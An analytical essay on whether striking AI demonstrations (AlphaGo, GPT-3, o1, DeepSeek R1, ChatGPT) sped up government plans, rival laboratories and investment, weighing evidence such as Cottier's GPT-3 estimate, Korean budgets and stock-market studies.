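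The science ministry also had its own reasons to want the plan. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers, described the plan as driven by a ministry that was losing influence and stood to gain a new office for promoting AI. Laskai thought the ministry was trying to regain authority over high technology from rival ministries and the scientific academies. If so, AlphaGo may have helped its officials argue for something they already wanted, because they could point to a defeat that hundreds of millions of people had watched. This is hard to distinguish from a real change in the leaders' beliefs, since either would have led to the same plan.

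It is not known whether China's government committed new money. Allen noted late in 2017 that Beijing had announced no total for its strategy, although he was sure that it ran into billions. Laskai found few concrete steps in its text. Kai-Fu Lee presented private investment as a response to the government's call, noting that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. Yet Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies were founded, and more was invested in them, in 2014 to 2016 than in all the years before. That boom began before AlphaGo played its first professional and was well under way before the State Council issued its call.

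I think the Sputnik account is partly right. AlphaGo probably made senior officials take AI more seriously and gave supporters of China's national AI plan an argument that non-specialists could follow. But there is no good reason to think the plan would have come more than a year or two later without the games. Ding found that its main immediate motive was economic growth, which AlphaGo did not change.

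### Plans that answer other plans

China's plan also affected South Korea. OpenGov Asia reported that in May 2018 the Korean science ministry announced a budget of 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure up to 2022. Synced recalled the AlphaGo pledge of two years earlier and added that this time the pressure came from China and its aim of a $150 billion industry. This was closer to funders copying other funders. It was not a demonstration effect, because a published plan does not show that a capability works. However, if AlphaGo did push China into its plan, some of South Korea's money in 2018 was a delayed result of the match in Seoul, and looking only at the weeks after a demonstration would miss it.

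The 2018 programme also makes it harder to tell what happened to the trillion pledged in 2016. The two cover some of the same years, so adding them together would count some projects twice, and a ministry that has fallen behind on one pledge can easily merge it into the next.

South Korea's enthusiasm did not last. In its 2024 budget, the government planned to cut AI research spending by 28.4 per cent, to 68.4 billion won, amid wider cuts to state-funded science. At a forum reported in The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts* (2024), the science ministry denied that this would harm innovation. The government had pledged a trillion won within two days of AlphaGo's match, but it planned these cuts in the year after the release of ChatGPT, a far more widely used program. The difference may reflect politics more than belief in AI, since the cuts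 covered much more than AI, but it shows that a demonstration can do little when a finance ministry wants to save.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had done a few months earlier. Alice Han reported in the Engelsberg Ideas essay *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* that R1 beat o1 on three well-known tests, two in mathematics and one in programming, and cost users about one twenty-seventh as much. She also reported signs that R1 did worse than American models on a range of private, practical tests.

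The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment, with the United States now the country taken by surprise, as China had been in Kai-Fu Lee's account. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell by 17 per cent in one day, and American technology stocks lost about a trillion dollars. Shares in energy companies fell too. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a Chinese company could train a good model cheaply, the industry would need fewer chips and less electricity than they had assumed. Han disagreed, arguing that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it and so increase demand for chips. Han cited the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that British demand for coal had risen as steam engines became more efficient.

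Han put the real Sputnik moment in 2016, when AlphaGo woke up the Chinese government and technology industry, and she called companies like DeepSeek a product of the fear that followed. If so, R1 was a very late effect of the Seoul match. But her essay also describes DeepSeek as the work of the private sector and of local programmers who share their code. This weakens her claim, because a trader can move from shares to language models without a national plan.

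The largest spending announcement of those weeks was Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres in the United States with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. President Trump announced it on 21 January, one day after R1 came out and six days before Nvidia's shares fell as investors reacted to the model. R1 cannot have caused Stargate, because three companies could not have agreed on a $500 billion venture overnight, but it may have made the project easier to defend afterwards. The political argument for a race with China also came before R1. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on relations with China had proposed a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every kind of mental work. It modelled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

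R1 had a large effect on share prices in the United States, but any effect on federal spending is hard to find. Han expected tighter controls on chip exports and more public investment, but she based that forecast on a mood that already existed.

South Korea gives much better evidence. On 20 February 2025, a month after R1's release, the presidential National AI Committee approved a plan to expand the country's computing power. Its *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) opens by describing a new phase of competition, set off by the "DeepSeek storm", in which the country needs stronger policy and financial support. The committee judged that South Korea was still more than a year behind the United States and had far too little computing power to build high-performance models.

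In April, the joint ministries' *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025) set out a proposed supplementary budget with about 1.8 trillion won for AI, including 1.46 trillion to buy 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of the year. Until these arrived, officials planned to use 1,166 GPUs from existing projects and rent another 2,600 from private owners. The GPU budget was nearly 50% more than the government's five-year pledge after AlphaGo. It was also about 21 times the AI research budget planned for 2024, though this compares chip purchases with research spending.

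A supplementary budget is money that a government asks for after parliament has settled the year's spending, so it is less likely than most announcements to be an old programme under a new name. In April the ministries said they wanted the 10,000 GPUs so that a national AI computing centre could begin work early. The centre was already in progress, with a competition for partners that ran until May and an opening expected by about 2027. By the government's own account, then, this was pull-forward. It saved at most about two years, and R1 accounts for only part of that, because officials knew before January that the country was short of chips. The mention of a "DeepSeek storm" in an opening paragraph is no stronger evidence than the reference to Mythos that Korean officials would make in 2026.

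R1 was famous for needing few chips, yet it helped persuade South Korea to buy 10,000 of them. South Korea was well behind the leaders, so it had reason to read R1 differently from Nvidia's shareholders. DeepSeek had shown that a latecomer in a country cut off from the best American chips could come close to the leaders. In the terms of the budget example, South Korea's p went up and its C went down, and a project that had looked hopeless at American prices looked possible with 10,000 GPUs. Fear probably played a part too, since a neighboring rival had just shown it could build such a model.

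The effect of R1's demonstration is harder to isolate than AlphaGo's because DeepSeek also published the model and an account of how it had trained it. Korean developers could start building on R1 at once, and some of their demand for GPUs may have come from that. But the committee approved its plan within a month and justified it by the state of competition, without mentioning anything Korean engineers had learned from DeepSeek. The proposal to buy GPUs came so soon that the demonstration probably mattered more than the published method.

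## Do rival laboratories move faster after a striking result?

Rival laboratories are likely to react to a demonstration faster than governments do, because they already employ people who can build such systems and don't need a parliament to approve the money. They also read one another's papers, so it is harder to tell whether they reacted to the result or to the method. The best-studied case is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020.

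GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, and OpenAI had changed little else in the design. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers had published "scaling laws", curves showing how predictably language models improve with more parameters, training text and compute. GPT-3 showed that these improvements could be useful. It could translate, answer questions, unscramble words and add three-digit numbers after reading a few examples in the user's request, whereas developers had usually had to train a model further for each task.

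For *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people in the field how surprising this had been. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, thought the engineering was impressive but was not surprised. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory recalled that several groups had been training larger models every few months and getting better results each time, but that not everyone had seen scale as the main reason for the improvement.

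The public took longer to notice. OpenAI's researchers wrote a deliberately dull paper and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied their big results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak until 11 July, then rose steeply to that peak in the week of 19 July. By then people with early access were posting examples on Twitter, and the most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software.

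### Who followed GPT-3, and when

Cottier looked for GPT-3's successors mainly in a public database, selecting language models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and estimated each one's cost and team size from the published papers. He also wrote to some of the people involved. Two of the nine were apparently failed attempts to match GPT-3, which show what stopped people from succeeding.

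DeepMind was the quickest. In December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, though it published nothing about Gopher for another year. The South Korean internet company Naver announced a 204-billion-parameter Korean-language model in May 2021, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs followed that summer. Google's researchers, who worked separately from DeepMind, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

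Meta was the first to set out to reproduce GPT-3 and succeed. It published its model, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that 11 people at Meta took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, compared with 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3. Cottier also estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because Nvidia's newer chips were much more efficient. Meta then spent about four months on evaluation and publication, so about 17 of the 23 months seem to have passed before its team started.

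Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the benefits of scale were. A demonstration should have the most effect in this situation, because only doubt about the payoff is holding the project back.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up GPT-3's successors without being strictly necessary, followed by donated computing power and then free software for training large models. His evidence for the effect of publicity was mostly a surge in searches and Twitter posts, which shows that people were paying attention but not that any research director changed plans. He wrote that he was very uncertain whether the excitement had strongly influenced any particular leading developer, which fits poorly with ranking publicity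 first.

### What the estimate of six months rests on

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. On this estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 without GPT-3, with a range from January 2021 to June 2022.

He started by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people in the field would have expected, and he averaged three answers. The average trend in training compute before 2020 would have reached GPT-3's level 25 months later than OpenAI did. Developers often used ten times more compute than the average, however, and allowing for that reduced the 25 months to 2. The researcher at the safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20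 per cent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered his estimate from 11 months to 6, because Turc had not been surprised and leading developers had been taking more interest in language models since about 2018. He also widened the interval, because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

Cottier shows the steps of his calculation, but its inputs are weak. The answers he averaged range from 2 months to 25. The 25 is itself an average of several trend lines, one of which put a model of GPT-3's size in October 2026. Without that line, the 25 falls to about 19 and the 11 to about 9. He also counts the safety researcher's remark twice, once in the average and again among the quotations he used to adjust it. Finally, how early GPT-3 came doesn't show how much it sped up other laboratories, because a laboratory can be astonished by a result and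 do nothing about it.

Better evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper also says that GPT-3 inspired the work. So GPT-3 sped up work that DeepMind had already begun, though Irving did not say by how much. He also did not make clear whether the push came from the GPT-3 paper, the excitement in July or what people at DeepMind already knew from contacts at OpenAI.

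Cottier also argued that rivals were not about to reach GPT-3's level independently, since nobody announced a comparable model for a year, which was more than enough time to build one. However, DeepMind had finished Gopher in December 2020 and kept quiet about it, so a lack of announcements is poor evidence that nobody was working on such a model.

The largest difficulty is that the GPT-3 paper also explained how to build GPT-3. OpenAI did not release the model or its training code, but it published the design, the size and a description of the training text. Cottier found that developers needed no further major algorithmic ideas after that. Rivals that read the paper learned both that scale worked and how much to use. The six months therefore reflect both the demonstration effect and the technical contribution.

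The paper may have contained little new technique. If GPT-3 was mostly a much bigger GPT-2, a rival who had heard only about its size and abilities would have known most of how to build it. DeepMind and Google could have worked out the rest, but the argument is weaker for smaller teams. The seven weeks between the paper and the excitement might have separated the effect of the paper from that of the Twitter posts, since a director moved by the paper would have changed plans in June and one moved by the posts would have done so in late July. Checking this would take internal records that Cottier did not have.

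Whether GPT-3 sped up the whole field depends on what OpenAI's rivals did next. Cottier argued that a leading laboratory cannot discover everything itself, so it advances faster when others work on the same problem and publish their results. For example, in March 2022 DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that following these laws cut the compute needed for a model of GPT-3's quality to about a third. If GPT-3 led DeepMind to work on scaling sooner, it probably also brought this discovery forward, and OpenAI could use it like everyone else.

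### Admirers without chips

Many people outside the richest companies were impressed by GPT-3 but could not build a similar model. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that in the two years after the paper, every publicly known model like GPT-3 came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or the state. He estimated that such a project typically spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81 times.

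EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, set out in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3 and release it for free. Google's programme of free computing for researchers did not give the group enough capacity. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, then let the group use its GPUs for free, but its budget was limited and chips were scarce. EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and released that model in February 2022. Sid Black, who did most of the work, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the skills to build the full model. Cottier suspected that this was too high, so a lack of compute may not have been the only obstacle.

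The other failure was PanGu-alpha, built by a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and it was clearly worse. Cottier could not tell whether they had run out of time or money or had met a technical problem they could not solve.

As in the budget example, believing in the result was not enough for either team. But publicity may also ease the limit on compute. French state agencies gave about €3 million worth of computing to BLOOM, an open model of similar size to GPT-3 that hundreds of volunteers helped to build. They probably would not have done so if GPT-3 had gone unnoticed. If so, the first two items in Cottier's ranking overlap, because publicity led to some of the donated compute.

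### A result without a recipe

In September 2024 OpenAI came closer to showing a result while keeping the method to itself. Its announcement of the o1 model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. Two graphs showed o1's score rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute to train it and as the model spent longer on its answers.

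OpenAI disclosed little about its method beyond its use of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and is rewarded when they work, to improve the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before it answers. It did not explain how it had rewarded the model or on which problems. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on the reasoning.

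This makes o1 a cleaner test than GPT-3, but still an imperfect one. Competitors could still learn from the announcement which two ingredients OpenAI had combined, and the graphs suggested that more training or more thinking time would improve performance. In Bostrom's terms this was an idea hazard, because the general idea was enough to guide a well-prepared developer.

Several developers were well prepared. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists techniques from 2022 and 2023 for getting better answers by letting a model reason or search for longer, and names o1 as a milestone in this work. Anthropic had already been giving its models hidden space to think, but OpenAI had taken the idea much further, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI. When o1 came out, Ellie Ramirez-Camara reported in a small industry newsletter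 that Google DeepMind was pursuing the same approach.

Rivals quickly followed with their own reasoning models. DeepSeek previewed one in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1. Alibaba released an open one later that month, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek published the full R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1. A day later, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reported that another Chinese company claimed its model matched or beat both o1 and R1.

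Moonshot cannot have built its model in response to R1, because the two came out almost together. Either o1 prompted both companies or both were following the same published research, and the dates fit either explanation. Meta had needed 78 days to train OPT-175B from scratch, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot could add reasoning to language models they already had. Four months was therefore long enough for a project that began after o1, but the ten weeks DeepSeek took to show a preview would have been tight.

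### What DeepSeek had before o1

DeepSeek's researchers described how they had trained R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began with the company's general language model and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the average of its group:

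advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others, without anyone showing it how to reason. During training, an early version's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew longer as it started to check its own work.

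DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical problems. So it already had the algorithm and some experience of using it on the kind of problem where R1 would do best. It had also been improving the underlying general model, which it released in December. In the first version of the R1 paper, the researchers credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought, and said that how to do this well was still an open question. In the introduction to the revised version, prepared for publication in *Nature*, they traced their work to earlier research on chains of thought and did not mention o1.

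Plausibly, DeepSeek was already working towards something like R1, and o1 showed it how far the approach could go. That would have justified giving more people and chips to a project that might otherwise have stayed mathematics research. Its funding probably did not change. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had "never been funding" but American export controls on chips, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. If o1 affected DeepSeek, it did so by directing attention, as Bostrom's attention hazard would predict.

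OpenAI suggested a different explanation, that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. If he was right, DeepSeek had technical help that OpenAI never meant to give, and o1 is a much worse test of the demonstration effect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek's success to new ideas built on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

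When referees for *Nature* raised the accusation, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages used to train the general model contained many answers written by those models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that no copying had occurred. But results from other laboratories that had since tried DeepSeek's recipe suggested to him that it probably worked well enough without copying. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning also counts against the strongest form of the accusation, because it left little of that reasoning to copy.

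There seems to be no estimate for o1 like Cottier's six months for GPT-3. Making one would require knowing what DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot were planning in August 2024. If all three were going to release reasoning models during 2025 anyway, o1 can hardly have sped them up by more than a year. The effect may also have differed a good deal between companies, as it apparently did with GPT-3, when DeepMind was already moving and Google was not.

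R1 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek gave away what OpenAI had withheld. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* (reprinted in Scientific American) that almost all the work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, said that DeepSeek "showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's small reasoning model on every test DeepSeek ran (DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*).

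In the four months after o1 appeared, its visible followers were a few companies that already had good language models and reinforcement learning expertise. University groups and small teams followed R1. This fits the idea that a demonstration mostly influences groups that are nearly able to reproduce the result themselves, while others have to wait for a published method. The comparison is rough, since companies rarely publish what they are working on and R1 was also a striking demonstration.

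### How far behind the followers are now

One measure of the gap between leaders and followers is how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to catch up with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. The open-weight model R1 came close to the closed model o1 in about four months.

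Recent estimates lie between these two. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at six months to a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still cited that figure in August 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an expert panel, judged in February that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent tests, and that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found a shrinking gap in scores from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

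A single test can make the gap between models look smaller than it is. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with its best closed one on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as the open model. But the best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the questions may no longer have been hard enough to separate them.

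Demonstrations can explain only part of why rivals caught up faster. Chips improved, far more money was available than in 2020, and several companies, many of them Chinese, began to publish strong models that others could build on. Each of these changes would shorten the lag even without a demonstration effect.

A shorter lag also does not mean that the leaders are moving faster. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes 2025 as a tight loop in which DeepSeek nearly caught up, OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models within months, and DeepSeek then updated R1 and closed most of the gap again. Each release was not necessarily a response to the one before. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, already existed when DeepSeek published R1, so R1 cannot have caused OpenAI to build it and at most gave OpenAI a reason to release it sooner.

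## Did ChatGPT cause the investment boom, or bring it forward?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. It is the strongest candidate for a demonstration effect in AI because OpenAI already offered software developers most of the abilities that surprised the public. Developers had been using its language models since 2020 through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A few days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave them text-davinci-003, a model of the same generation.

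In January 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, discussed the reaction to ChatGPT in the comments under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it came mainly from OpenAI training ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and making it much easier to access than the version for developers. He also thought most people hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 was or how far language models had come since. In his view, any improvement in the model itself mattered less. Another commenter had tested whether the older text-davinci-002 could pass for a person in conversation and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. The excitement may therefore have come partly from a better model and partly from people finally being able to try abilities that earlier models already had.

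Dallas Card wrote in *ChatGPT Dominance* that the research community had already felt most of the shock of ChatGPT when GPT-3 came out, or earlier, while for many other people ChatGPT was their first real exposure to such systems. The public's view of AI was therefore far behind what it could already do. Whether ChatGPT changed any budgets depends on whether the people who controlled the money were also behind.

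### Google already had a chatbot

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Nico Grant and Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported in December 2022 that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products until a conference it expected to hold in May. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's sources said that Google wanted generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in all its services with more than a billion users within a few months, and the *New York Times* reported plans for more than 20 AI products in 2023.

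Google already knew how to build a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT, and it had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which made headlines in the summer of 2022 when a Google engineer wrongly claimed it was sentient. Google showed the public a limited version that year under the name AI Test Kitchen. According to PPC Land, Pichai later said that the version he had seen inside the company was "a lot more toxic", and that Google may have had a higher bar than others for what it would release.

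Google also had a commercial reason to wait. More than 80 per cent of its revenue came from advertising, and someone who gets one good answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertised link. In the budget example's terms, Google's p was already high, but the V of a chatbot was doubtful because the product might take revenue from its main business. ChatGPT raised L, the loss from staying out, because if people were going to ask a chatbot anyway, Google would lose their searches whether or not it offered one.

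Fortune (2025) reported Pichai as saying that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line". If so, ChatGPT brought that launch forward by months. The claim suits Pichai because it makes Google look cautious rather than slow, but it is plausible because Google already had LaMDA. However, it covers only the launch of a product, and Google could have launched a chatbot in the spring of 2023 without moving hundreds of people or promising AI in every large service.

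Pichai has also played down the release. He called it "a little bit of a buried launch" and suggested that the signal that mattered came from programming, where engineers could more easily see how much OpenAI's models had improved. The memo and recording from 2022 are better evidence of what Google's managers felt that December than his recollection several years later. Both accounts may be right if ChatGPT alarmed the managers of the search business while Google's engineers were already watching OpenAI for other reasons.

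### Microsoft was already worried

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's (2026) report on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. The 2023 investment came soon after ChatGPT's release, and people often cite it as the start of the boom.

An email shown to the jury weakens that reading. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Satya Nadella wrote to colleagues that he feared Microsoft would become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* Microsoft could also follow OpenAI's work closely as its main investor and supplier of computing power, so Nadella is very unlikely to have learned what OpenAI's models could do from a public website.

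He may have learned how much people would want them. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion on its investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). At that payoff, and ignoring what Microsoft stood to lose by staying out, the whole investment would break even with about a one-in-seven chance of success. But Microsoft wrote those documents after ChatGPT's success, so we can't tell from them what payoff its managers had expected a few months earlier.

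When Microsoft and OpenAI began discussing the $10 billion matters more than when they announced it, because a deal that size takes a long time to negotiate. If they were already close to agreement in November 2022, ChatGPT could have changed the terms but not the decision. If the talks started in December, it could have changed much more. The earlier payments give only a rough idea of what Microsoft would have done without ChatGPT. If it had doubled its payment again, it would have paid $4 billion in 2023, leaving $6 billion to attribute to ChatGPT. But two payments are too few to establish a trend, and the cost of training OpenAI's models was rising much faster than that.

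### What investors learned

Share prices have one advantage over executives' memories, which is that investors set them every day and lose money when they are wrong. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT's release raised the value of American companies whose employees do work that such programs could speed up or take over.

They started with 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of what people do in different occupations. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's own models, whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality, either straight away or once developers had built more software around it. They used the answers to score each occupation's exposure, and used millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out which occupations each company employed. They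 then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed. This investor gains only when the most exposed companies do better than the least exposed ones, so a general rise in the market largely cancels out.

In the two weeks after 30 November 2022, shares in the more exposed companies gained over 0.4 per cent a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, puts the difference at 0.44 per cent a day, and the current abstract gives it as 5 per cent over the whole fortnight. By 31 March 2023 the total difference had passed 9 per cent. It was about as large between companies in the same industry, which makes it less likely that investors had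 merely become keener on technology companies. Publishing and computing companies gained as a group and finance companies lost, although within finance the more exposed companies did better than the rest.

This is good evidence of a perception gap. If investors had already known what language models could do, they would have had little reason to change their minds when OpenAI put one on a free website. The gap in returns also kept widening for several weeks, as one would expect if investors were finding out gradually.

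The study covered only one release, so it could not separate the effect of ChatGPT from any other news that fortnight that favoured companies with many office workers. Exposed companies also tend to have fewer physical assets and higher valuations than others, and may respond differently to news about the economy. More importantly, the study measured expected savings on labour, not spending on AI. An insurer's shares could rise because software might do its clerks' work, even if the insurer had spent nothing on AI.

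Share prices also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the investment boom or brought it forward. They jump when investors learn something they did not expect, and the jump is about the same size whether investors would otherwise have learned it in three months or in ten years.

### Where the money went

Contrary to the usual picture, the flood of money into AI after ChatGPT did not reach all of Europe. Venture capital for AI in the European Union's 27 member states had not risen back above its 2021 level by 2025, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). Investment looks stronger for Europe as a whole because 65 per cent of its AI venture capital in 2025 went into computing infrastructure, compared with 28 per cent in the EU. But one combination of investor and country accounts for most of Europe's infrastructure funding.

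Investment peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so measuring growth from 2022 counts some recovery from a slump as an effect of ChatGPT. The hiring data have the same problem. In a published index of AI hiring, the median of 27 countries was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020, fell below zero for the next three years, and then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. The rise came about eighteen months after ChatGPT, and part of it only restored the earlier level. More venture capital in one year was associated with more AI hiring the next, but only when the calculation allowed for differences between countries and years, so the link is weak.

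Very large deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. A few companies therefore account for most of the boom, and the relevant perception gap is the one among their leaders. This also fits the pattern among GPT-3's followers. European investors could be as impressed by ChatGPT as American ones, but they had fewer local companies that were nearly able to compete with it.

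ChatGPT's influence as a demonstration is harder to find in later spending. PPC Land put Google's current bet on AI at $180 billion, eighteen times what Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2023. In December 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year. By then investors could judge by sales figures and three years of better models. Investment that follows sales is a response to a successful product, and ChatGPT would have attracted it even from people who already knew what language models could do.

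### Ten billion dollars

Christiano wrote his post to defend his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. His longest argument in the comments was with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. They disagreed about whether RLHF had made ChatGPT succeed and how much ChatGPT had sped up AI.

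Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The figure's match with Microsoft's $10 billion payment seems to be a coincidence, since he later explained that he meant the whole industry.

Christiano objected that ChatGPT had made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models. "That gap was going to get closed sooner or later," he wrote, and he expected that GPT-4's release would probably have closed it. He found it reasonable to call ChatGPT's release a very destructive decision, but not to count the whole $10 billion as money AI would never otherwise have received. He thought it better to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

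He also thought Habryka's way of assigning credit would lead to absurd totals, because someone could make an equally good case for the importance of OpenAI's existence, Google's decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, or the release of GPT-3. If each gets credit for a large part of the boom, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

Habryka replied with a calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, of which about $100 billion would go to start-ups and new organisations and the rest would be spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought that this total could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain:

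0.5 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $50 billion, and 0.5 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $125 billion

ChatGPT would have to explain between 8 and 20 per cent of that amount to be worth $10 billion. Habryka found this easy to believe because ChatGPT was the most successful AI product so far, and said even 40 per cent would not be crazy.

Another commenter thought the totals far too high. If four companies each spent $50 billion, with twice as much going to equipment as to salaries of $300,000, each would have about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees working on AI. The commenter guessed that the large companies would together spend about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion. With Habryka's other assumptions unchanged, ChatGPT's contribution falls to between $3 billion and $7.5 billion. That is still 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and the effect on timing depends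 on this share.

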